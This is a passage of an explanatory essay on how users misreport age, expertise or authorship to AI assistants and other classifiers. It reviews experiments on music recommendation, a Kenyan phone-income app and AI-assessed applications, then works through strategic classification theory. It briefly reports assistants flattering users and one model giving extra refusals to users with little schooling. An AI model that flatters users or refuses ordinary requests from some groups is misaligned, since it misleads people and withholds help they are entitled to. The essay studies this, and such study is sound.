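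The evidence that this happens is indirect. Zhou and colleagues found that models mirror the vocabulary of a request, so a user who borrows professional terms to support the claim will probably get more of them back. But their requests were about writing, and none tested whether people could use the answers safely. The finding that claimed expertise barely affects agreement is also little help in Alice's case, because her problem is an omission and she has stated no mistaken belief for the assistant to challenge.

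Alice wanted an answer without padding. She could have said, "Give me the full answer, briefly and in plain words," which would have changed the style without changing the assistant's estimate of her knowledge. Her lie changed both, even though she needed that estimate to be right.

### Hiding who wrote the draft

Suppose Alice, back at work, wants to know whether her report is any good, so she pastes it in and says a colleague wrote it. She is trying to avoid what Syco-bench, a public benchmark for flattery, calls attribution bias, where a model favours an idea more when the user presents it as their own than when they present it as somebody else's. Models' scores on this test vary substantially and are only weakly related to their scores on the benchmark's other three tests, one of which measures whether a model sides with the user in an argument. Alice therefore can't assume that an assistant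 that judges arguments impartially will be frank about her writing.

People already use tricks like hers. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, dating from the second half of 2025. Some users had pretended to be a different person to see whether ChatGPT would still praise them. Others had removed every hint of the answer they hoped for. One suggested asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, rather than saying you felt unwell after eating one and asking whether they are an allergen. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions to reduce flattery. Noshin and colleagues had searched for posts about flattery, so this figure doesn't show how common the habit is among users generally.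 But the posts do show people changing how they present themselves to get harsher answers, which isn't what "gaming" usually means.

It is less certain that the harsher answer is more accurate. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific manuscripts under prestigious names, obscure names or no names. Each model's average scores differed by no more than 0.06 points across the three conditions, and the names did not affect how many errors it found. This is some evidence against a general bias towards important authors, though none of the authors was the user asking for the review. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises earlier studies that did find labels matter. In one, AI judges preferred texts labelled as an expert's and ranked those of unknown authorship last. If Alice's marks drop when she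 removes her name, the assistant may have stopped flattering her, or it may be marking down anonymous work.

Naming a rival as the author could overshoot in the same way, since it hints that criticism would be welcome. Alice does better not to say who wrote the report, which withholds information but isn't a lie. She is also much safer than she was with the paracetamol, because if the assistant says that her second section contradicts her first, she can check by rereading them.

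### When a false description pays

The gain *G* from misreporting can be split into two parts:

G = R − L

*R* is what the user recovers by escaping an unjustified difference in treatment. *L* is what the user loses because the answer no longer suits them. With the draft, *L* is close to zero, because the quality of a report does not depend on who wrote it. With the paracetamol, Alice recovers only a shorter answer and loses a warning she needed. A 60-year-old who poses as a 25-year-old to get an exercise plan recovers nothing.

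The hard cases involve both a real *R* and a real *L*. In 2024, a user with little schooling who claimed to have a degree might have avoided Claude 3 Opus's extra refusals (*R*), but could also have received an explanation they couldn't follow (*L*). Leaving out their schooling and asking for plain language would probably have served them better, because the models in that study did well when given no biography.

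Leaving an attribute out doesn't always work, though, because the assistant may infer it from a name, a job or a favourite sport, or a stored profile may already contain it. Misreporting makes most sense in these cases, when the assistant acts on something it should ignore and the user has no honest way to prevent this. Even then, misreporting helps only the user who does it. Other people with the same attribute still get the worse answer, and many of them have no display that shows why.

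## Experiments in which people were told how they are judged

Participants in the chatbot studies had almost no reason to describe themselves falsely. Researchers have given people such a reason in experiments with other systems, including a music player, a phone app that paid cash and several job assessments. In each experiment, they told participants something about how the system would judge them, then recorded what the participants did.

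### Likes, listening time and a promise

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two kinds of listener on a music service. A naive listener reacts to the current song in whatever way they enjoy most. A strategic listener also considers what the service will recommend next, and may skip a song they like because they don't want more like it. Only the strategic listener's behaviour should depend on how they think the algorithm works, or on whether recommendations will follow.

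The researchers built their own music player and recruited 750 people online. They analysed data from 657 of them, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. They told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend artists to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on Spotify.

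Before a second five-minute session, one group was told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another was told that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and a third was told nothing new. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

Participants liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs if they thought likes mattered most, and 6.4 if they thought listening time did. The first figure is about 1.8 times the second, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The group given no new information fell in between. Average listening time hardly differed between groups. Those who thought it mattered most seemed to vary it more, staying longer with some songs and leaving others sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

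The promise of recommendations also changed participants' behaviour. Those who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on other controls, such as pause. They seem to have hurried through the songs to give the algorithm more to learn from, and so to have heard less of the music they enjoyed.

### Did participants only obey?

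Someone who hears that an algorithm looks at likes may click "like" just because the experimenter seems to want it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain their results. The promise of recommendations increased clicks on controls even though it didn't mention any button. Each participant also saw only one version of the study's purpose, so they could not easily tell what the researchers were comparing.

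The instructions about listening time didn't mention likes either, yet they reduced likes and dislikes by 3.0 compared with giving participants no new information. Participants had apparently assumed from other services that likes count, and used them less once another signal seemed more important. The promise led people under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips but older people only 1.3 more, a difference that obedience alone doesn't explain.

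These arguments are more convincing for the promise than for the instructions. If people were using likes to improve their own recommendations, the instruction about likes should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues looked for this difference and found no clear sign of it. People who didn't expect recommendations may have been following habits from real music services, or doing what they thought they were being asked to do.

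The promise is therefore the better evidence that people adapt for their own benefit. It led people who often use music services to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for people who rarely use them, presumably because frequent listeners care more about good recommendations.

### Misleading clicks that make the estimate more accurate

After the sessions, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% described clearly doing so in daily life, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and the share it counted as clear cases varied widely over ten attempts. The question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it.

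Participants gave specific examples in their answers. One clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping the music player would play more punk. Others open a private browsing window or keep several accounts so that a link from a friend doesn't affect their recommendations. One YouTube user clicks "like" on things they dislike and "dislike" on things they enjoy, to avoid being pigeonholed.

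The Blink-182 fan wasn't gaming the algorithm. The like misrepresented what they thought of the song, but it gave the algorithm a better idea of their taste. The YouTube user comes closer to gaming, because they want the service to be unsure what they enjoy. As with profile edits, a company that saw only the clicks could not tell the two motives apart.

### Paying people to look like high earners

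A field experiment in Kenya removed this ambiguity by paying people for a label whether or not it was true. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) had 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi install an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as when they called or texted. It imitated lending apps popular in Kenya, which use such records to decide how much to lend. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid cash. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as having a high income based on their phone use. In other weeks, they could earn money for being classified as intelligent or as having one of six other characteristics.

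The researchers decided at random who saw the rule behind the guess. Some participants saw only the target and the reward. Others also saw a formula and a calculator with sliders that showed what a given week of phone use would earn. An example formula in the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) starts at 200 shillings, deducts 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent and another for every 10 evening texts, and adds 5 shillings for every 10 calls made. They rounded the numbers because people in focus groups had struggled with decimals.

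### The price of one more text

Before testing these rules, the researchers spent several weeks measuring how hard it was for people to change each behaviour. They paid each participant for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call, and chose the behaviour and the rate at random. Some rates were negative, so people lost money by doing more. The researchers compared these weeks with weeks without a reward to measure how much each behaviour changed for each cent.

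To turn these movements into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assume that each step away from a person's habits is harder than the last. If someone normally sends *x₀* texts a week and now sends *x*, the cost is

½ · c · (x − x₀)²

where *c* measures how hard texting is to change. A rule that pays *β* per text earns the person *β · x*. They will keep adding texts until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens at

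x* = x₀ + β / c

For sent texts, the estimated *c* was 0.035 with money in cents, so a payment of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, *c* was 0.48, so the same payment should produce only about two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder still to increase, since somebody else has to make them. The average length of a person's calls barely responded, with an estimated *c* of about 3 million.

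People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Participants who rated their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%, so asking people about their skills would not have revealed most of the variation.

### A rule that expects to be gamed

A standard statistical method chooses its weights by looking at how people behave when nothing depends on it. With a single behaviour, it picks the constant *α* and the weight *β* that minimise the average of

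(y − α − β · x₀)²

where *y* is the payment a person ought to receive, given their real income or other characteristic. The robust method replaces people's normal behaviour with the behaviour it predicts once they know the rule. It minimises the average of

(y − α − β · (x₀ + β / cᵢ))²

where *cᵢ* is the cost for person *i*. The weight *β* now appears twice, because a larger weight makes more use of the information in someone's texting but also gives them more reason to change it. The researchers could not know every future user's cost, so the method averages over the range of costs they had estimated.

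Gaming makes the rule less accurate when people change their texting by different amounts. If everyone changed by the same amount, adjusting the rule's constant would correct for it, and the rule would predict as well as before. Suppose high earners normally send fewer texts. Once the rule is public, a low count may belong to a high earner or to a low earner who is good at gaming. The robust method therefore tends to put less weight on behaviours that some people can change easily.

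The standard rule for income, from a common method called LASSO, paid 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.542 cents per call but deducted only 0.107 cents per text sent, plus a further 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening. It also dropped incoming texts, which the standard rule had slightly rewarded. The researchers limited every rule to three behaviours so that people could read it on a small phone screen.

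### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what a rule paid someone and what that person's real characteristic called for. Averaged over all eight characteristics, the errors were:

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one would raise the error by only 9.3%. Both figures are uncertain, with standard errors of about 6 and 4 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported increases of 23% and 8%, using three characteristics instead of eight. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage after disclosure was $0.19, which could easily be due to chance because there were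 fewer than a hundred weekly results for each rule.

The rules were also poor at guessing people's characteristics in the weeks without rewards, when phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The 23% is therefore how much worse a weak predictor became, and a more accurate one might lose more or less.

Participants who didn't see the rule also tried to earn the money, but they often guessed wrong. The income rule rewarded calls and penalised texts, yet people who knew only the target made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts on average, though this result could be due to chance. Across all the challenges, the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction 38.5% of the time when the rule was secret and 75.4% when participants could see it. In terms of the earlier inequality, disclosure raised *p*, the chance that a change works. Whether secrecy still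 works once people share what they learn is a separate question in the theory.

The experiment shows how well people can game a rule when they are invited to. The app openly offered money for looking like a high earner, so nobody had to feel that they were cheating. According to the 2020 version, the researchers had also discussed with each participant how someone might change different kinds of phone behaviour. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many people would try it unprompted.

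Measuring costs this way takes weeks and a budget for rewards, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including economists, research staff and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The costs implied by these guesses were too low and only weakly correlated with the measured ones (0.30). They might still be good enough for some uses. In the 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that a disclosed income rule would have an error of $3.88 with the standard method, $3.64 with the guessed costs and $3.59 with the measured ones. For intelligence, the guessed costs gave no improvement.

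### Guessing what an AI wants

People can adapt to a rule they haven't seen if they think they know what it rewards. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) told participants only whether an AI or a human would assess them. Across 12 studies with 13,342 people, those who expected an AI tended to present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

| Setting | Participants | Effect size |
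|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for an event-planning job | 278 | d = 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | d = 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | d = 0.30 |
| Self-description, with an added group that expected no assessment | 1,138 | d = 0.26 |
| Ranking one's own traits for a place in a research pool | 1,789 | r = 0.11 |

*d* is the gap between the AI and human groups in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. In the college study, for example, people rated how analytical their approach was at 6.00 out of 7 when they expected an AI to judge them and 5.59 when they expected a human. The freelancers' result is the weakest evidence because the researchers could not assign them to the two job advertisements fully at random.

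In the last study in the table, participants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well the traits described them, and the ranking helped decide whether they could join the pool. In the human-assessed group, the ranks of the four analytical traits typically added up to 18, the total for an even mixture. In the AI group the typical total was 16, equivalent to moving one analytical trait up two places. That is a small change, smaller than most of the effects on questionnaires where nothing was at stake.

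People who expected no assessment rated themselves 5.42 for being analytical, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more for the AI, which suggests that their self-descriptions for the human were closer to the truth. Goergen and colleagues calculate that 27% of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment if an employer had required a score of at least 6. People's answers vary between sittings anyway, so chance probably accounts for part of that figure.

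The effect depended on a belief about AI that may be false. In the college study, participants thought the AI would favour analytical traits much more than a human would. In a later study, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, and the difference between AI and human assessment disappeared. When another group explained why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, they ranked their analytical traits even lower than people who expected a human assessor.

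Telling people about the assessor had opposite effects in these studies and in Kenya. The Kenyan participants didn't know the rule, and learning it helped them game it. Goergen's participants already had a rule in mind and stopped adjusting to it once they doubted it. Telling people how they are judged can therefore reduce strategic self-presentation if they had been adapting to something the assessor doesn't reward.

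### From playlists and payments to assistants

These experiments differ most in what people want from the classification. A music listener wants the service to estimate their taste accurately, because errors lead to songs they dislike. Everyone in the Kenyan income challenge wanted to look like a high earner, whatever they earned. Most of an assistant's estimates are like the music service's, so showing users their estimated age would probably lead to many corrections and little gaming. Estimates used to restrict someone as a minor are closer to the Kenyan challenge.

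The payments in Kenya also made the gain unusually clear. Participants could use a calculator to see what ten more calls would earn, and a typical weekly payout of about $4 was close to a typical loan from a Kenyan lending app. Assistant users rarely know what a different label would get them unless they try it and compare the answers, as some TalkTuner participants did when they switched the user's gender. The size of the Kenyan response is therefore a poor guide to what assistant users would do. Money isn't necessary, though, because a promise of better recommendations was enough to change how people clicked in the music experiment.

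Gaming could be more or less common with assistants than in these experiments, because people use assistants for longer. The music player's second session lasted five minutes, and the effect of its instructions might have faded over months of ordinary listening. Kenyan participants had a week for each challenge, and the researchers prevented them from applying a rule they had already seen to a later challenge that kept it secret. People who use an assistant every day can learn from one conversation what to write in the next, and a live dashboard would let them learn faster. They may therefore guess better than the participants who weren't told the rule, even if the company never publishes its own.

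None of these experiments showed people their current classification, as a display would. Participants learned what the system would look at, what it would reward or who would judge them. A user who sees "education: low, 70%" learns the result without the rule behind it, and Goergen's results suggest that users would come up with their own theories about that rule. Someone who thinks that assistants give better answers to educated people might start writing more formally, whether or not this assistant does so.

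The effort involved would also differ, because Kenyan participants had to make real calls to raise their scores, whereas an assistant user can claim to be a pharmacist in one sentence. To measure this effort for its own assistant, a company could do as the Kenya team did and offer volunteers a small reward for one change at a time, such as using fewer emoji or writing longer sentences, then record how much they change.

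## What strategic classification theory predicts

A company that had measured how easily users can change each cue would still have to decide how much to rely on each one. Strategic classification addresses that decision by studying classifiers whose subjects change their features in response to the classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that favours applicants from homes with many books, because children from such homes tend to do well. Once parents know that the school considers the number of books, they can fill an attic with cheap books nobody reads, and the number no longer helps the school choose.

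### A threshold within everyone's reach

Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two moves. The designer first commits to a classifier *h*, which accepts or rejects people according to their features *x*. Each person then sees *h* and moves to whichever *x′* gives the highest value of

h(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here *h(x′)* is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and *c(x, x′)* is the cost of moving from *x* to *x′*. (Hardt and colleagues used 1 and −1, which doubles the value of acceptance.) People stay where they are if the classifier already accepts them or if getting accepted would cost more than it is worth. The designer wants the final decisions to match what people were like before they moved. In terms of the earlier inequality, p × G > C, the model sets *p* to 1 and gives everyone the same positive gain.

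Suppose that *x* is a single score between 0 and 1, and that people at 0.5 or above are qualified. Raising a score takes 2 units of effort per point, and acceptance is worth 1 unit of effort, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.5. If the designer publishes the obvious threshold of 0.5, even someone who starts at 0 can reach it with no more effort than acceptance is worth, so everyone passes.

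A threshold of 1.0 restores accuracy. Someone at 0.4 would have to pay 1.2 and gives up, while someone at 0.5 pays exactly 1 and passes. But a qualified person at 0.6 now pays 0.8 for an acceptance that cost nothing under the lower threshold. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the designer's options look like this:

| Published threshold | Who passes | Correct decisions | Average cost to a qualified person |
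|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Everyone | 50% | 0 |
| 0.75 | People who started at 0.25 or above | 75% | 0.125 |
| 1.0 | People who started at 0.5 or above | 100% | 0.5 |

Raising the threshold works only if the cost of moving is high enough. At a cost of *k* per unit, people will move by up to 1/*k*, so a perfectly accurate threshold must be at 0.5 + 1/*k*. That is above the top of the scale when *k* is less than 2. At a cost of 1.25, for example, everyone who started at 0.2 or above can reach even a threshold of 1.0. Below a cost of 1, even a person at 0 gains by moving to the top if necessary, so everyone can reach any threshold and the score no longer separates people.

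With many features the calculation is harder, but Hardt and colleagues found a fast method for getting close to the best possible rule for one family of costs. In this family, every profile has a cost, and moving to a higher-cost profile costs the difference. An optimal rule is to accept every profile above a certain cost, so how well the features predict success matters only for choosing that cutoff. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard to find, which means that no known fast method works in every case.

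### Cheap words

Wording is easy for users to change, since adding a technical term or claiming a profession takes seconds. If every user wanted the label "highly educated" and knew which words produced it, no threshold on a probe's score would separate educated users from the rest. The company would have to ignore wording and look for evidence that takes longer to produce, such as months of professional work in the stored chats.

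*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that when a score combines several features, and the effort of changing each one grows in proportion to the change, a person changes the feature that raises the score most per unit of effort. A user who wanted to look educated would therefore copy educated people's vocabulary rather than take a course.

Two things limit this prediction. Users rarely know which words affect their label, and most of the small edits tested in the August experiment left the label unchanged. A false cue can also hurt the user if the assistant believes it, as when a traveller writes "five-star" to look wealthy and is offered expensive hotels. If *c* includes these losses, it can exceed the benefit of a cue that takes only one second to type.

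The theory also predicts that people who change their behavior to be accepted will stop just past the threshold, because going further takes more effort and gains them nothing. On a live dashboard, many users would stop rewording their question as soon as the label changed, so their scores would bunch there. A company could look for this cluster in its logs, though users who were correcting a mistake would stop in the same place.

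### What honest people pay

The last column of the table shows the social burden, which Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* as the least effort a qualified person must make to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. They assume that looking more qualified always takes effort, that bigger steps take more, and that looking less qualified takes none. They prove that, under these conditions, any threshold more accurate than the ordinary one also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate threshold imposes the highest burden of any that a designer would have reason to consider.

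Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice will often be in between. An aid organisation deciding whom to help after a disaster loses supplies to people who exaggerate their need, but those in real need are least able to prove it. In lending, borrowers already open extra credit lines just to improve their scores, even when they are able to repay.

Alice's claim to be a pharmacist could have the same effect on real pharmacists. If enough people made it falsely, the company might ask for a registration number instead of accepting the claim. Pharmacists would then have to spend time providing one, and some would settle for the simplified answer.

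The burden can be smaller than it would be under the most accurate rule. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) describes a training procedure that penalises rules that are hard on users. Levanon and Rosenfeld report that users gained a lot for a small loss of accuracy. They explain that the designer's and users' interests partly align, since both benefit when a qualified person is accepted. The trade-off is worse in the example above, where lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.75 removes three quarters of the burden but makes a quarter of the decisions wrong.

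### When changing is harder for some people

The effort needed to raise a score can also differ between groups. Suppose a score depends on fluent English, and raising it by one unit takes 2 units of effort for native speakers and 4 for non-native speakers. People at 0.5 or above are still qualified in both groups. The right threshold for native speakers is still 1.0. Non-native speakers will raise their scores by at most 0.25, so the right threshold for them is 0.75.

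A designer who must use one threshold for everybody will make mistakes. A threshold of 1.0 rejects qualified non-native speakers who started between 0.5 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.75 accepts unqualified native speakers who started between 0.25 and 0.5. Any threshold between the two produces some of each error. Hu and colleagues prove that undeserved acceptances always fall in the group that can change more easily, and undeserved rejections in the other. A twofold difference in effort is plausible, since the Kenyan phone users differed by about that much.

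Qualified people in one group can also start further from the threshold than those in another. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in job applications, which careless applicants make but so do careful applicants writing in a second language. They found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, and each increase in the lending threshold widened the gap in how much effort the two groups needed to reach it. Assistants that treat typos as a sign of little schooling put some users at the same disadvantage.

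One reply is that a designer can equalise the burden of manipulation across groups. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, show that the usual fairness rule, accepting the same share of each group, does not do this. Two groups can have the same acceptance rate while the rejected members of one are much further from the threshold. When Keswani and Celis limited the difference in burden directly, it almost disappeared in their simulations. They treat manipulation partly as a remedy for bad decisions, and want that remedy to take everyone about the same effort. Black activists, for instance, reword inoffensive posts because moderation software wrongly flags them.

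Their method sets a separate threshold for each group, so the designer has to know each person's group. An assistant can often only estimate this. If it lowered the threshold for users whose wording suggested that they were writing in a second language, native speakers could imitate that wording to qualify.

The designer could instead pay part of the disadvantaged group's costs, but Hu and colleagues found cases in which this backfires. In one, the designer covers 44% of the costs and raises the threshold from about 0.40 to 0.55, because more of the group can now meet a higher one. The designer gains, but no applicant is better off and some in both groups are worse off. Hu and colleagues add that the designer can prevent this by keeping the threshold the same when introducing the subsidy. By contrast, *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) finds that large enough subsidies shrink the gaps between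 groups. However, those subsidies lower only the cost of recourse (the steps that the system offers to people it has rejected), not the cost of manipulation.

A slider like TalkTuner's is a simpler way to equalise the effort of changing a classification, because setting an attribute takes everybody one click. But when every change takes almost no effort, a score can't tell users apart if they all want the same label.

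### Changing the label or changing the person

In the models discussed so far, people who respond to the classifier change how they look to it but not what they are. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider an employer that favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond to the rule improve. If good programmers just happen to contribute more, applicants who respond raise their scores without becoming better programmers. Miller and colleagues call the first response improvement and the second gaming. They prove that designing a classifier that rewards improvement requires working out what causes what.

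How people respond to a rule depends on how much effort each response takes, as well as on whether the rule uses a cause or a symptom. A rule based purely on a symptom still encourages improvement if people find it easier to change the cause and the symptom together than to fake the symptom alone. For example, precise technical questions are a symptom of knowing a subject. When studying was the easiest way to write such questions, an assistant that gave fuller answers to them would have encouraged study. Now it is easier for a user to ask another chatbot to rewrite a vague question in expert language.

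Many of the attributes in a user model, such as age, can't be improved. Writing more formally might make a user seem older, but it doesn't change their age. Skill, knowledge and clarity can improve, so seeing the label "beginner" might prompt some users to study and others to pretend they know more than they do.

Miller and colleagues' definition of gaming doesn't fit every edit a user might make to a displayed classification. If Alice deletes a false inference that she has a long-term illness, their definition would count this as gaming because the label changes but her health doesn't, even though the label is now more accurate. They analyse whether an applicant changes the quality that the employer wants to predict, not whether the employer's original prediction was wrong. They acknowledge that calling something gaming often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of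 whoever runs the system.

A classifier can become less accurate even when users respond to it by actually improving. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) points out that a classifier learns the relationship between features and outcomes before people respond to it, so any change in the outcomes, good or bad, can make its predictions wrong. For example, a programmer who studies hard after seeing the label "beginner" may still write short, hesitant questions, and the assistant may keep explaining basic concepts such as loops.

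A designer can also learn which features affect the true outcome by watching what happens when people change them in response to the classifier. *Gaming Helps!* (2020) models a decision-maker who learns this way. A tutoring assistant could, for example, check whether students who start to show their working also get more answers right.

### When users want the correct label

In all of these cases, people want the same label whether or not it is true of them. That assumption suits loans and admissions but poorly describes someone asking for a recipe. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, distinguish predictions *about* users, on which somebody else bases a decision, from predictions made *for* them, as in search or recommendation. In the second kind, both sides want the prediction to be right, so users still change their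 behaviour in response to the classifier, but they do so to help it predict correctly.

Only the first term of the user's calculation changes. People now choose the *x′* that gives the highest value of

[h(x′) = ỹ] − ½ · c(x, x′)

where *ỹ* is the label that the user believes to be correct, and the bracket is worth 1 if the classifier agrees and 0 if it doesn't. (The ½ appears because Levanon and Rosenfeld keep the original scoring of 1 and −1.) Users can be wrong about themselves, and *ε* is how often that happens.

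Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned if some classifier makes no more errors after people have moved than the best classifier would make if nobody moved. They show that this holds when

s + m · ε ≤ e

*m* is the share of users who can change their label, *s* is the share of all users whom the classifier mislabels and who cannot change their label, and *e* is the lowest error rate possible when no one changes their label. Users who can change their label end up with the one they believe is correct, so the classifier mislabels them exactly as often as they are wrong about which label is correct.

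In a hypothetical example, 80% of users can change their label, and the classifier is wrong about a tenth of the other 20%, or 2% of all users. If no one could change their label, the best possible error rate would be 15%. If the users who can change their label are wrong about themselves 5% of the time, total error falls to 2% + 4% = 6%. If they are wrong 20% of the time, it rises to 18%, and the company would do better to prevent changes. The break-even point is when they are wrong about 16% of the time.

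Levanon and Rosenfeld also ask when users should rely on the classifier rather than their own beliefs. The classifier is the better guide only if its error rate on people who can't move is no higher than users' error rate about themselves. In the example, the classifier is wrong about 10% of those people, so users with a 5% error rate would do better to state the label outright. Hardly anyone is mistaken about their own age, so if an honest user's age matters to the answer, it is better for an assistant to ask than to infer it. Inference can be more useful for deciding how much background an explanation should assume, or which of several styles a user will like, because people are much less sure about these.

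Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the idea on a dataset of 290 shoppers, each of whom had rated 40 coats from a set of 300. Simulated shoppers adjusted their profiles so that the recommender would have been right about coats they had already tried. Levanon and Rosenfeld trained a recommender to account for these adjustments. It was more accurate than a standard one when shoppers had as few as four earlier coats to go on, and its advantage reached 6.4% with 24 coats. Even the standard recommender did better when shoppers adjusted their profiles than when they didn't.

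The gains were largest when the simulated shoppers measured errors the same way the recommender did. Levanon and Rosenfeld conclude that a company in this position should explain its system to users, because users who understand it can help more effectively. Real shoppers would not adjust a profile so exactly, but the listener who liked a Blink-182 song they hated to get more punk was trying to do the same thing.

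Many uses of an assistant fit this description, such as asking for an exercise plan, a recipe for a diabetic or an explanation at the right level. For these uses, the theory supports showing users the estimate and making it easy to change.

If a label decides who gets a discount, a restricted feature or a fuller answer, users want the favourable label, and the analysis by Hardt and colleagues applies again. The woman who got better answers from TalkTuner under the male setting had this incentive to misreport her gender. It would disappear if the chatbot answered equally well under both settings.

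Alice's paracetamol question is harder to place, because she wrongly thinks she will do better if the assistant takes her for a pharmacist. The general version of Levanon and Rosenfeld's theory allows for this mistake by separating perceived benefit from actual benefit, so aligned interests protect a user only if she recognises them.

A user can also have reasons both to report an attribute accurately and to misreport it. A 16-year-old has good reason to give the right age for a training plan and a motive to give the wrong one to escape restrictions on minors. If both uses draw on one stored age, a 16-year-old who lies to escape the restrictions also gets a training plan for the wrong age. Whether incentives are aligned therefore depends on everything the company does with an estimate, including uses that the display doesn't mention.

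### What happens when the assumptions fail

Hardt and colleagues assume that the designer knows what movement costs. A wrong estimate can cause many classification errors. Suppose the designer in the first example believes that movement costs 2 per unit and sets the threshold at 1.0. If the real cost is 1.25, unqualified people who started between 0.2 and 0.5, 30% of the population, get in. If the real cost is 4, the rule turns away half of the qualified people. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) train the classifier to do as well as possible under the worst of several plausible costs. They also consider designers who can alter the costs, such as a bank that makes its own credit cards easier or harder to get. An assistant company also alters the cost of movement when it decides how many clicks an edit takes.

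A second assumption is that everyone responds perfectly to the classifier. Milli and colleagues doubt this because people usually learn how a classifier works gradually. They cite self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that a designer could start with the ordinary threshold and raise it gradually as this knowledge spreads.

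The example shows why raising the threshold too early is a mistake. Suppose a share *r* of people respond as the theory predicts and the rest do nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, the errors are the unqualified people who respond, who make up *r*/2 of the population. With a threshold of 1.0, the errors are the qualified people who don't respond, who make up (1 − *r*)/2. The stricter rule is better only if more than half of all people respond. On the public deliberation site, fewer than one in ten people had ever revised an opinion. If users of an assistant were as passive, the stricter rule's errors would mostly fall on qualified people who had never thought of gaming it.

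The break-even point depends on how people's scores are distributed and on what they have at stake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged how hard gaming was. Unlike spammers, most people who talk to an assistant don't make money by getting past a classifier.

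The assumption that fits assistants worst is that everyone wants the same outcome. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) drops this assumption and lets people prefer different labels. It also criticises the family of cost functions for which Hardt and colleagues found their fast method. In that family, moving between any two profiles must take no effort in at least one direction, so if looking older takes effort, looking younger must take none. An assistant's users might have to make an effort in both directions.

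Raising the threshold no longer helps when users prefer different labels. Some want the assistant to treat them as experts, others want it to assume they know nothing, and some in each group are wrong about how much they know. If the label is easy to change, users all get the one they prefer, so it reflects their preferences rather than their knowledge. That is enough for choosing a tone or length, but not for deciding whether to leave out a warning about paracetamol.

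## Whether hiding the classifier prevents gaming

Most models of strategic classification assume that people know the rule before they respond to it. A company could try to prevent gaming by keeping its rule secret. In American credit scoring, FICO, Experian and Equifax already treat their formulas as trade secrets.

### The case for secrecy

The best evidence for secrecy is the Kenyan phone experiment, in which the standard rule's error rose by 23% when participants could read the rule. Those who couldn't read it often changed the wrong behaviour. Secrecy can also spare honest people some effort, because a company that expects no gaming has no reason to raise its threshold.

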